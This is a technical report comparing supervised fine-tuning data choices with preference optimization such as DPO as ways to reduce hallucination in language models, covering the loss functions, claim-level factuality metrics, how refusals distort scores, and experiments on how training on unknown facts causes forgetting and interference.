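# Supervised data composition versus preference optimization as remedies for confabulation in AI models

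## What is being compared, and how is confabulation measured?

Confabulation, more often called hallucination, is fluent output from an AI model that is false or unsupported by the document or image it should be based on. A model may state the wrong birthplace for a musician, or add to a summary a figure that is not in the source text. Developers try to reduce such errors in the later phases of training, mainly in two ways. They can change the example answers that the model learns to imitate (supervised data composition), or train it on comparisons between better and worse answers (preference optimization). This report compares how well the two methods reduce confabulation.

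Either method can raise or lower the rate of false claims, depending on who wrote the training answers and whether those answers were fact-checked. Which method does better also depends on how a test scores refusals and short answers, and on whether answers must match the world or a supplied text or image.

### From base model to assistant

Pretraining adjusts a language model's parameters to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model holds a great deal of factual knowledge, but it continues text and does not reliably answer requests. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to reproduce good answers to a set of prompts. Data composition refers to the makeup of this set of prompts and answers, including which tasks it contains and in what proportions, who wrote the answers, and whether the base model already knows the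 facts in them.

Preference optimization usually comes next. Its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the fine-tuned model produces two answers to the same prompt and a human labeller picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original fine-tuned model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that a developer can train on the pairs directly, without the reward model or reinforcement learning. Factuality studies commonly compare their method, DPO, with SFT.

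### The two losses

Each method adjusts the model's parameters so as to lower a number, the loss. For SFT the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the target answer, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training pairs. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the set. The loss depends only on the probability of the target answers and falls as they become more probable.

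The loss minimized in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does not depend on whether an answer is true. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, illustrate this with the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A model that almost always replies "idk, probably Paris?" is nearly always right, but it has a very high loss if the training text contains any other wording. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many cities, including wrong ones, has a much lower loss. They make this point about pretraining, and SFT minimizes the same loss on a smaller dataset.

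The DPO loss works on triples of a prompt, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is again the average, here over all triples. For any answer $y$, the ratio $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the answer's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the SFT model. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the new model close to the reference. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

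The ratios come from the reinforcement learning problem that DPO replaces. Rafailov and colleagues take the known solution to the problem of maximizing reward while staying close to the reference model, and rearrange it to express the reward of an answer as $\beta \log (\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so the rest of the reward can be computed from the language model and the reference model.

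Before training, both ratios equal 1, so the bracket holds $\log \sigma(0)$ and the loss is about 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer while halving that of the rejected one, the loss drops to about 0.626. It drops by the same amount if the preferred answer's probability stays the same and the rejected one's falls to a quarter, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios. The loss can even fall when the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference methods, lists this "likelihood displacement" among the known failures of training on fixed pairs.

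The gradient, the direction in which each update moves the parameters, makes the difference from SFT plain:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,w\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The weight $w$ is large when the model still ranks the rejected answer above the preferred one. The first term inside the brackets is the SFT update, which raises the probability of the preferred answer. The second term, which SFT lacks, lowers the probability of one specific rejected answer.

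SFT lowers the probability of other answers indirectly, since probabilities must sum to one, but it cannot target a specific false biography. If a developer deletes that biography from the supervised set, the model is no longer trained to produce it, but it isn't trained to avoid it either. In principle this favors DPO, which can train against a specific answer, but the result depends on the quality of the preference labels. If a human or automatic labeller chose the answer that looked more helpful without checking its facts, the update may well move the model away from the truth. Such preferences also tend to favor longer answers.

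### Errors about the world and errors about a source

The word "hallucination" covers errors that need different evidence to detect. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) separate claims that contradict real-world facts from claims that are inconsistent with the input, and study only the first kind. Tian and colleagues note that summarization and translation researchers use the term for output the reference text does not support, even when the output is true. For models that read images, the standard case is a caption that names an object missing from the picture.

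Grounding means only that the given source supports a statement, so a statement can pass a test of factual accuracy and fail a test of grounding, or the reverse. If a summary of an undated letter gives the correct date, the date is accurate but ungrounded. A faithful summary of a mistaken article is grounded even where it repeats the article's errors.

The type of task matters for the choice of remedy. A model answers questions about the world from what it stored in pretraining, so it matters whether the base model already knows the claims in the answers it is trained on. When the prompt supplies a document, training can teach the model to stay within that evidence without teaching it any new fact. Image models can also misperceive the image, and they have their own benchmarks. A result from one of these settings is therefore weak evidence about another.

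### Scoring an answer claim by claim

A biography of two paragraphs may contain forty statements, most of them right. A verdict of "true" or "false" on the whole is useless, and a verdict on each sentence is not much better: Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Their measure splits an answer into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and checks every one against a chosen source. For an answer $y$ with a list of facts $\mathcal{A}_y$ and a source $\mathcal{C}$,

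$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of facts in } \mathcal{A}_y \text{ that } \mathcal{C} \text{ supports}}{|\mathcal{A}_y|}$$

FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts that the model answered. In the original study, the prompts asked for biographies and the source was Wikipedia. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which estimated a system's overall score with an error below 2%. Among 2023 systems, InstructGPT scored 42.5% and ChatGPT 58.3%. But ChatGPT's average covers fewer prompts, because it declined 14.2% of them while InstructGPT declined 0.5%.

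Biographies suit this method because nearly everything in them is checkable. Other answers mix facts with advice, metaphor and opinion. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, therefore extract only verifiable claims, those that describe an event or state with enough detail to look up, and check each against up to ten web search results. VeriScore also penalizes thin answers. Let $S$ be the number of supported claims, $T$ the number of all claims, and $K$ the number expected of a full answer in that domain. Then

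$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

with a score of zero if $S$ is zero. $P$ is factual precision, the share of an answer's checkable claims that the evidence supports. $R$ stands in for recall. Take $K = 20$ and two answers to the same question. A cautious one makes 10 claims, 8 of them supported, for a precision of 0.80 and an $F_1$ of 0.53. A fuller one makes 30 claims with 18 supported. Its precision is only 0.60, yet its $F_1$ is 0.72. Which answer is "more factual" depends on the number one reads.

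The weakness of $F_1@K$ is the choice of $K$. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims that all tested models made in a domain, so a model's score depends on which other models are tested. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses VeriScore as its main measure, takes the median number of supported claims instead. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), a reproduction of five training methods, found that changing the pool of models could shift $F_1@K$ by more than 0.1 for identical answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) drops $K$ and reports precision and the detail level, $S$, as two numbers, which are harder to misread than any single score. The cautious answer above has a detail level of 8 and the fuller one 18.

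Precision alone can be very misleading. In the reproduction by Amatya and colleagues, the FAITH method had the highest precision on biographies, 0.374 against 0.351 for the untrained model, but its answers contained an average of 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12 for the untrained model.

An "unsupported" claim is not necessarily false. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims with search results, which supported 55% of the claims and contradicted under 3%. The rest were inconclusive, mostly because the results did not settle some part of the claim. VeriScore puts contradicted and inconclusive claims in one class. Among claims on which both human annotators agreed, Amatya and colleagues found that their automatic checker was correct on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The choice of source also matters. When Wikipedia articles replaced web search,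 the precision of the methods that write long biographies fell by about twenty points, and their ranking changed. Differences of two or three points between training methods deserve little trust unless both scores come from the same checker and source.

### What a refusal does to the score

Suppose a model writes 100 biographies with an average precision of 40%. After further training, it refuses 50 of the requests and averages 50% on the rest. Its new score depends on how the metric scores refusals.

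| Treatment of a refusal | Score before | Score after | A study with this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded from the average | 40% | 50% | Min and colleagues |
| Counts as fully supported | 40% | 75% | Becker and colleagues |
| Counts as zero, having no claims | 40% | 25% | Amatya and colleagues |

The 75% is the average of fifty perfect scores for refusals and fifty scores of 50% for biographies the model wrote, so it overstates how accurate those biographies are. The rise from 40% to 50% may not mean that the model writes better biographies either. If the fifty it now refuses would have averaged 30%, the other fifty already averaged 50% before training, and training changed only which requests the model answers.

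That can still be worthwhile. At 20 claims per biography, the model used to produce 800 supported and 1,200 unsupported claims, and now produces 500 of each. Users who worry about errors benefit from the 700 fewer unsupported claims, but users who want information lose 300 supported ones. Precision on answered prompts, the refusal count and the number of supported claims together show this tradeoff, which a single score combining the gain and the loss would hide.

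Becker and colleagues report a real case similar to the invented one. They compared ordinary SFT with Recall Rewrite, which removes from the training answers any claim that the base model cannot consistently recall. On 500 biography prompts, refusals rose from 4 to 252 and the score rose from 34.1 to 76.4. Refusals contribute 50.4 of those 76.4 points. Pooled across the biographies the model wrote, the share of supported claims rose from 36.0% to 56.2%, a large gain but much smaller than the rise in the score. The total number of supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. Becker and colleagues give all these figures and attribute the higher score to a more conservative policy, not to better writing at equal coverage.

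Excluding refusals can make a model's accuracy appear to improve even when it gives fewer correct answers. Amatya and colleagues tested a published checkpoint of KnowRL, a reinforcement learning method for factuality, on 500 short factual questions. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, as its developers had reported, but refusals rose from 10% to 93% and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. Excluding answers too short to contain a claim creates a similar problem. On one set of prompts, FAITH's precision was 0.101 with such answers scored as zero and 0.781 with them excluded.

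A refusal is the right answer when a document does not contain what the user asks for. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, includes ten unanswerable questions among its 100 and gives refusals full credit on them. On the answerable questions, two of its systems beat a third, which had a strict instruction to refuse, by about 0.10. Including the ten unanswerable questions erased that lead, and the two systems scored slightly lower than the third overall. The uncertainty intervals for the overall comparison include zero, so this result does not prove that the strict system is better.

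### What differs besides the loss

Most experiments that compare DPO with SFT change more than the loss. They also differ in who wrote the training answers, whether a fact-checker selected them, and whether the DPO model had already gone through SFT. Each of these factors alone can produce a difference in results.

A pilot experiment in *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the source of the training answers matters. It used Llama-2 7B, a small open model, trained to write biographies. Before fine-tuning, the model had a FActScore of 39.1. DPO on pairs of the model's own biographies, ranked by FActScore, raised it to 41.6. In another run, the preferred answers came from the same model with access to retrieved Wikipedia passages, and the rejected ones from the model without it. The retrieval-backed texts were far more accurate, yet DPO on these pairs lowered the score to 23.5,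 18 points below the other run with the same loss. SFT on the model's own biographies gave 37.9, less than 4 points below the better DPO run. Training answers that the model itself produced are called on-policy data, and if only one method gets them, the comparison measures a difference in data rather than in method.

Even those 4 points cannot be attributed to the loss alone. The SFT run imitated all ten biographies the model had written for each person, regardless of accuracy. The DPO run used the same texts plus a fact-checker's ranking of them, which gave it information about accuracy that the SFT run lacked. Tian and colleagues likewise used every sampled answer as an SFT target and fact-checked pairs for DPO. A fairer supervised baseline would imitate only the answers that score best on a fact check. Chen and colleagues trained such a baseline by sampling ten answers per prompt, running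 VeriScore on each, and using the most precise as the SFT target.

However, their DPO model started from that SFT model, as is usual. Such an experiment measures what DPO adds to SFT, not how well DPO would work in its place. If only the finished pipeline is scored, one stage may also get the credit or blame for what the other did. For example, Amatya and colleagues reran the recipe of Chen and colleagues at about a tenth of the published training steps, with online reinforcement learning as the second stage. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 41.6% to 23.6% after the supervised stage, and then to 23.1% after reinforcement learning. The final score alone could lead readers to blame the reinforcement learning for the whole drop.

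Online reinforcement learning on a factuality score is closely related to preference training. In GRPO, the variant most common in this field, the current model writes a group of answers to one prompt and a scorer such as VeriScore rates each. The update then makes answers rated above the group's average more likely and those rated below it less likely. GRPO therefore pushes the model away from bad answers, as DPO does, and Raheja and Pochhi place both in one family for this reason. But GRPO uses new answers at every step, and its reward is usually a formula that may also count detail or relevance, whereas DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. Because of these differences, a gain from GRPO is not evidence that DPO would have produced it, and this report gives their results separately from here on.

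## How can supervised fine-tuning teach a model to make things up?

Supervised fine-tuning can make a model less truthful even when every training answer is true. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave what became the standard explanation in a talk in April 2023. According to The Decoder, he described a base model as holding a store of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it how to turn those facts into answers. Suppose the training set asks for the genre of Star Wars and gives the answer "Sci-Fi". The model has this fact from pretraining, so it only learns to output what it has stored. But the set might also ask for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, when the answer, *Solo*, never appeared in pretraining. The loss still rewards the model for producing a title, so it learns to produce a plausible one without knowing the answer.

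Goldberg (2023) spelled out the argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. When the base model doesn't know the answer to a training question, fine-tuning may make it memorize that one question-answer pair, which does little harm or good. Or the model may generalize from the pair and learn to make things up. Developers fine-tune because they want generalization, and they can't easily leave such questions out, since they don't know what the base model knows. Schulman and Goldberg both expected problems when a small model imitates a larger one's answers. Goldberg added that the small model might also copy the larger one's refusals on questions the small model could have answered.

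Schulman proposed reinforcement learning as the remedy. Supervised examples can teach a model to express doubt, but Schulman thought only a reward could teach it when to do so. Neither Schulman's talk, as reported, nor Goldberg's post relied on a controlled experiment. In a comment on the post, one reader objected that the supervised models in OpenAI's own InstructGPT paper hallucinated less than those also trained with reinforcement learning. Another replied that this was true only of the largest model.

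### Testing known against unknown facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this argument experimentally. They first had to find out which facts a base model already knew. Using a method called SliCK, they asked the model each question ten times, each time after a different set of four worked examples, and recorded its most probable answer and 16 random samples. If none of these 170 answers was correct, they classed the fact as unknown. They sorted known facts into three grades by how often the most probable answer was right. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a collection of short factual questions built from the Wikidata database. The model, PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model of the time, did not know 36% of the answers.

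Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions covered other facts, so a correct answer had to come from pretraining. Accuracy fell as the share of unknown facts rose, and it fell further with longer training. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. It performed best after 5 to 10 passes through the data (epochs), when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples from the training data made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, the model had memorized everything, and the unknown examples had clearly reduced its accuracy.

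A simple linear fit describes the pattern well ($R^2 = 0.86$):

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

$|D|$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. If half the set is unknown, learning that half should lower accuracy by about 4 points. With such a set, observed accuracy fell from 43.0% at its best to 38.8% after 50 epochs. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question absent from training, though the coefficient for unknown facts there was only −3.0. Training on unknown answers to "Where is X located?" could thus hurt answers to "Who founded Y?". Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge.

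They also trained on one grade of fact at a time:

| Training facts | Base model's most probable answer | Accuracy at best point | Accuracy after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known | Never right, but some random samples are | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | Never right, nor is any sample | 37.5% | 25.8% |

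After 50 epochs on unknown facts alone, the model answered 55.8% of the highly known test questions correctly, down from 95.6% at its best point. Training worked best with facts that the model recalled only some of the time, rather than with the most familiar facts. Training on these partly known facts taught the model to recall other such facts more often.

Replacing the unknown answers in the training data with "I don't know" stopped the decline in accuracy. When half the training set was unknown, the model was right on 61.8% of the questions it chose to answer, both at its best point and after 50 epochs. But it answered only 58.7% of the questions at its best point and 55.6% after 50 epochs, so it got about 36% and 34% of all questions right, compared with 43.0% and 38.8% for the model that always answered. Relabeling the data therefore reduced the number of wrong answers, but also the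 number of right ones.

Fine-tuning on facts that appeared in pretraining can still harm a model's factual accuracy if the model stored them weakly. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) showed this with a small model whose pretraining was fully controlled. Every fact in the fine-tuning set had appeared in pretraining, some often and some rarely. Fine-tuning on the most common facts gave about 10% better accuracy than fine-tuning on the rarest. The gap shrank with longer pretraining, as the rare facts became better established.

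Their explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a transformer (the standard architecture of language models) weighs the parts of its input. Asked for a person's occupation, a model can use what it stored about that person, or ignore the name and say "actor", a fair guess for anybody. For a one-layer transformer, Ghosal and colleagues define the salience of a fact with subject $s$, relation $r$ and answer $a$ as

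$$S(s,r,a) = \phi(a)^\top W_V\,\phi(s)$$

where $\phi$ turns a token into a vector and $W_V$ is the matrix in which the model stores its associations. Salience measures how strongly the subject alone points to the right answer. The model gets the fact wrong once its attention to the subject drops below $d/S$, for some constant $d$, so the weakly stored facts fail first. Fine-tuning on low-salience facts moves attention away from the subject and toward the wording of the question, while high-salience facts pull it back. The knowledge remains in $W_V$, but no longer determines the answer.

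Tests on two small open models, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, agreed with the theory. Fine-tuning on the better-known half of the data beat fine-tuning on the less-known half by 7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, by 6% on PopQA and by 4% on EntityQuestions. The better-known half alone did as well as the full set. This need not conflict with the finding that highly known facts are not the best training data, because a better-known half would normally include many facts of the middle grade. For PaLM 2-S, the highly known and maybe known grades together made up 47% of EntityQuestions.

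### New facts and forgotten ones

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) treat the hallucinations caused by fine-tuning as forgetting. They count an error as a hallucination only if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts from EntityQuestions, then tested it on other highly known facts that were not in the fine-tuning data.

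In the first one or two epochs, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. That accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. There was no such drop when Kaplan and colleagues trained on known facts only, which is good evidence that the new facts, not fine-tuning itself, caused it.

| Training run | Unknown facts learned | Held-out known facts answered correctly |
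|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known facts only | None in the set | 95.8% |
| Update attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Update feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| LoRA, best setting | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

The attention-only run froze the feed-forward layers, where earlier research found that models store much of their factual knowledge. The model still learned to answer in the right format, but it learned almost none of the new facts and kept the old ones. This suits a developer who wants to teach a style without new content. The method is less dependable on larger models. With Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, updating all the attention layers did not give the same protection, but updating just one component of those layers did.

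Self-distillation lets the model learn the new facts while it keeps most of the old. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model for one epoch on known facts, froze a copy as the "teacher", and then continued on the full set with an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\tau^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_\theta\big)\big]$$

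The KL divergence is zero when the teacher and the current model give every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as their predictions become more different. The average is over the token positions in the training data. The weight $\lambda$ was 1, and the temperature $\tau$, which sets how concentrated both distributions are on their top tokens, was 0.5. The first term pushes the model toward the new answer, while the second discourages other changes in its predictions. With self-distillation, accuracy on the held-out facts ended about 2 points below its peak, compared with 15 points with standard SFT. Relative to the run with known facts only, accuracy was 5 points lower with self-distillation and about 18 points lower with standard SFT.

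It matters that the penalty applies to the model's outputs. Held-out accuracy was between 78% and 84% with penalties on parameter changes and with LoRA, which restricts updates to a small number of added parameters. In a related test with made-up places, applying the KL penalty to only the 76 most probable tokens at each position worked about as well as applying it to the full vocabulary, but applying it to 76 random tokens did not help at all. It seems that training needs to preserve the balance among the plausible answers.

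Developers do not usually fine-tune on lists of isolated facts, so Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with model-written answers. A larger model picked out the examples with factual content and wrote short questions about them, which were used only for testing. Standard SFT ended 7.4 points below the highest held-out accuracy of any run, compared with 1.7 points for self-distillation and 0.9 for attention-only training. In AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers with reference answers, the self-distilled model scored 52.3% and the standard one 50.5%, a difference within the noise of the test. Attention-only training scored 47.2%, still well above the base model's 38.8%.

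The Alpaca result is in the same direction as the main experiment's but much weaker. Standard SFT on this ordinary instruction data left the model only 2.6 points less accurate than the base model, a difference of about six of the 229 test questions. Most of the 7.4-point drop was accuracy the model had gained early in training.

### Habit, capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues weigh three explanations for why learning one fact might destroy another. The first, from Schulman, is that the model copies the habit of answering whether or not it has the knowledge. The second is that a model has limited room for facts, so new ones push out old ones. The third is interference, in which a new fact disturbs stored facts about similar things because the model represents similar things in similar ways.

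The explanations make different predictions, which Kaplan and colleagues tested with invented places. Half the runs used name-like places made by recombining pieces of real names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and the other half used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Every place was paired with the question "Which country is X located in?" and a real country as the answer. If the model were picking up a habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds should do equal harm, since both train it to give answers it has no basis for. If it were running out of capacity, a million identifiers should do as much harm as a million names.

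The model learned all the invented facts in every run. When those facts were about a million invented places with name-like names, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. When the places had random identifiers instead, accuracy fell by between 0 and 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. Changing the answers to invented country names or random labels made little difference, so the damage depended on the names of the places.

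A further test replaced one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of random identifiers, to get degrees of likeness. Kaplan and colleagues measured how similar the base model's internal representations of these names were to those of real cities, before any fine-tuning, and then trained on 10,000 facts of each kind:

| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Points lost on real places |
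|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Names with two random pieces | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Names with one random piece | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like throughout | 0.71 | 10.3 |

They explain the pattern with a simple model of memory. Each subject $x$ has a vector $k_x$, its key, and each answer $y$ has a vector $u_y$. The memory is a matrix $W$ that sums the products $u_y k_x^\top$ over all stored facts, and the score of an answer $y$ for subject $x$ is $u_y^\top W k_x$. One training step on a new fact, with subject $j$ and answer $a$, changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

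$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of Greece for Milan, in proportion to how similar the model's representations of the two places are. If this happens often enough, Greece scores higher than Italy for Milan.

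In this account, forgetting grows with the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with the old one. This correctly predicts the order of the four rows, but not the amounts of forgetting. Given the similarities in the table, a million random identifiers should cause more forgetting than 10,000 name-like places, but in the experiment they caused less. Kaplan and colleagues call the account qualitative and claim only that it predicts orderings.

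Interference is therefore the best-supported explanation for errors on short questions about facts that the model used to know. The experiment does not rule out the habit account for open-ended answers. It counts only lost knowledge, whereas Schulman's argument is mainly about questions that the model could never answer. Every test question also had exactly one country as its answer, whereas a model writing a biography has to decide how many claims to make and when to stop. A habit of always supplying a birth date would show up in a biography even if the model had forgotten nothing. Both explanations can be true because they account for different errors.

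### What a model says when it does not know

The main evidence for the habit account comes from Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They start from the loss. On an unfamiliar training question, the model has no useful association to build on, so it is hard to fit the individual answer. It can still lower its total loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions look like in general. The best such blind guess is

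$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the target answer or the reward for example $i$. $P$ is a single distribution of answers for all of these questions, whatever they ask. In SFT, the minimum is simply the mix of answers attached to the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would fall back on this mix whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

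In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on four-option questions from MMLU. In one training set, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D, but the correct answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. The fine-tuned model answered familiar test questions normally. As the questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved closer to half B and half C.

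An experiment on TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, is closer to ordinary use. One model was trained on the true answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A second model was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that answer more often as familiarity fell. A control model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, assigned to questions at random. It also gave that answer to some test questions, but no more often to unfamiliar ones. Contrary to Schulman's view, a supervised set can therefore teach a model when to answer "I don't know", provided that someone has first sorted the questions by how familiar they are to the model.

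Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. Kang and colleagues gave a reward of 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining. A blind guess among four options earns −1.75 on average, so on unfamiliar questions the model guessed at random when the reward for abstaining was −3 and abstained when it was 0. Schulman was right that a reward can teach a model the limits of its knowledge, but a poorly chosen reward can teach it to guess just as well as SFT can.

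These tests also used short answers. Becker and colleagues provide supporting evidence for open-ended answers. When they rewrote training answers to match the base model's knowledge, false claims in biographies fell and refusals rose. This result does not isolate the effect of the habit, because the rewriting model could also turn a training answer into a refusal, and removing unknown claims should also reduce interference.

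### How the damage spreads between tasks

All of these experiments used direct questions. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, added tasks that require reasoning. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and major, and taught a model (mainly Qwen 2.5-1.5B) about 2,000 of them in an extra round of pretraining. The model therefore knew about only those 2,000. They used 1,000 of these for known training examples and the other 1,000 for test questions. The unknown training examples came from the 1,000 people the model had not been taught about.

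Replacing all the training facts of one kind, such as majors, with unknown ones cut accuracy on that kind of question by more than half. It also lowered accuracy on questions about the other attributes and, somewhat more, on real-world questions from EntityQuestions. The overall share of unknown facts in the training set poorly predicted the harm. When some known majors remained, accuracy declined slowly until the unknown ones dominated, but when none remained, even a small number of unknown majors reduced accuracy severely. A developer who adds a small batch of facts of an entirely new kind may see the same severe loss.

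In the reasoning tasks, the model had to recall a fact and then work with it, such as deciding whether two people's majors belonged to the same field. Training the model on one of these tasks with people it didn't know hurt its performance most on that task, followed by plain questions, even those about the real world, and then the other reasoning tasks. Dang and colleagues traced this to shared wording. They wrote variants of each task with similar or different wording, and with the same or a different meaning. Accuracy fell by 17 to 19% on variants with similar wording and by 6 to 7% on those with different wording, while meaning made little difference.

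This is in tension with Kaplan and colleagues' results on invented places, where the question wording was always the same and random identifiers still did almost no harm. Shared wording alone is evidently not enough to cause harm. Dang and colleagues varied the wording but always used name-like subjects, while Kaplan and colleagues varied the subjects but kept the wording fixed, so how the two kinds of similarity combine remains an open question.

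Dang and colleagues also found that attention to the person's name dropped along with accuracy, much as Ghosal and colleagues' theory predicts. A penalty that held the attention layers' outputs close to their starting point reduced the harm, which suggests that the shift in attention helps cause it. However, the penalty also lowered accuracy by 3.67% when all the training facts were known.

Their remedy, KnownPatch, ends training with a small set of known facts. When a model trained only on unknown facts was then given known ones, equal to 20% of the data, its accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Training on the same examples in shuffled order worked less well. Accuracy recovered even for kinds of fact missing from the final set. The model could hardly have relearned those facts from examples that did not contain them, so the earlier training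 had probably blocked its access to them without erasing them.

### Changing the loss instead of the data

Methods that filter or rewrite the answers in the supervised set reduce false claims, but other remedies keep the unknown facts and change how the model trains on them. Self-distillation used the same 16,000 facts as standard SFT, including the 8,000 unknown ones, but changed the training objective. The main experiment still required sorting the facts, because the teacher trained only on known ones, though in the Alpaca test the method received the raw data. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) keeps the training answers and adds a loss term that discourages high confidence in poorly supported facts. KnownPatch changes only the order of the examples.

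Kaplan and colleagues note that self-distillation is related to the drift penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and DPO has a similar constraint. If a model trained with DPO retains more of its knowledge than one trained with plain SFT, this constraint may be the reason, rather than the comparisons between answers. A fair test would give the supervised model the same constraint. The constraint alone does not make preference data safe. Gekhman and colleagues warn that DPO may also introduce new knowledge, as it probably did with the retrieval-backed answers in the FLAME pilot.

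## How far does better supervised data reduce false claims?

If SFT does harm because the training answers contain facts that the base model lacks, a developer can try removing those facts. Becker and colleagues compared several ways to do this on one base model, Qwen3-4B, and one small instruction set, the English part of Open Assistant 1. They used 3,468 prompts and answers from the opening exchanges of its volunteer-written conversations. Recall Rewrite scored best, but its large gain on biographies came mostly from refusals. A simpler filter scored far lower on biographies, yet it removed about a third of the false claims while keeping almost all the true ones.

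### Recall Rewrite, step by step

Recall Rewrite first splits each training answer into claims. GPT-5 mini, a commercial OpenAI model, does this and all the later steps except answering the questions. The model then identifies claims that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions or inferences from the prompt. These made up 38% of the 64,301 claims, and the method always keeps them.

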